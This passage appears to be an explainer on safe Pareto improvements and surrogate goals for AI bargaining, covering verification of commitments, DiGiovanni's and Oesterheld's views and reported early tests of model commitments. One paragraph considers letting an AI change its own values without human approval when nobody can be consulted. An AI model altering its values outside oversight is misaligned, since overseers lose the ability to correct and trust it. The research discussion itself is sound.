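The guarantee also assumes that the agents commit independently, know each other's payoffs and find each other's commitments fully credible. An arrangement can improve on what agents would have done by default without being the best one available. A target that adopts a surrogate goal may be better off than if it had done nothing, but it might have done better by committing never to pay. Oesterheld raises this objection in general terms. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to answer it by looking for changes that improve on any strategy an agent might have chosen.

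### What the other side has to verify

In a token game, the players can check after the papers are revealed whether each has acted as promised. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, each program also has to verify how the other would have bargained in a case that never happened, against an opponent that didn't offer the fallback.

DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty. A threatener might only need to see that the owner has changed the AI's goals and left all the bargaining to it. An AI that really doesn't want the rival to burn money has no reason to become reckless. But if the owner still decides what the AI should demand, she may ask for more, because a failed negotiation no longer harms anything she values. A surrogate goal may therefore work only if the agent adopts it before anyone makes other decisions about how to bargain.

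Decisions that developers make now could rule out these arrangements later. For example, an AI forbidden to change its values without human approval couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, but developers would have to trust the AI to recognise what counts as a surrogate goal.

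DiGiovanni thinks AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but he isn't confident enough to rely on it. In his experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements, and says a shortage of researchers is limiting the work.
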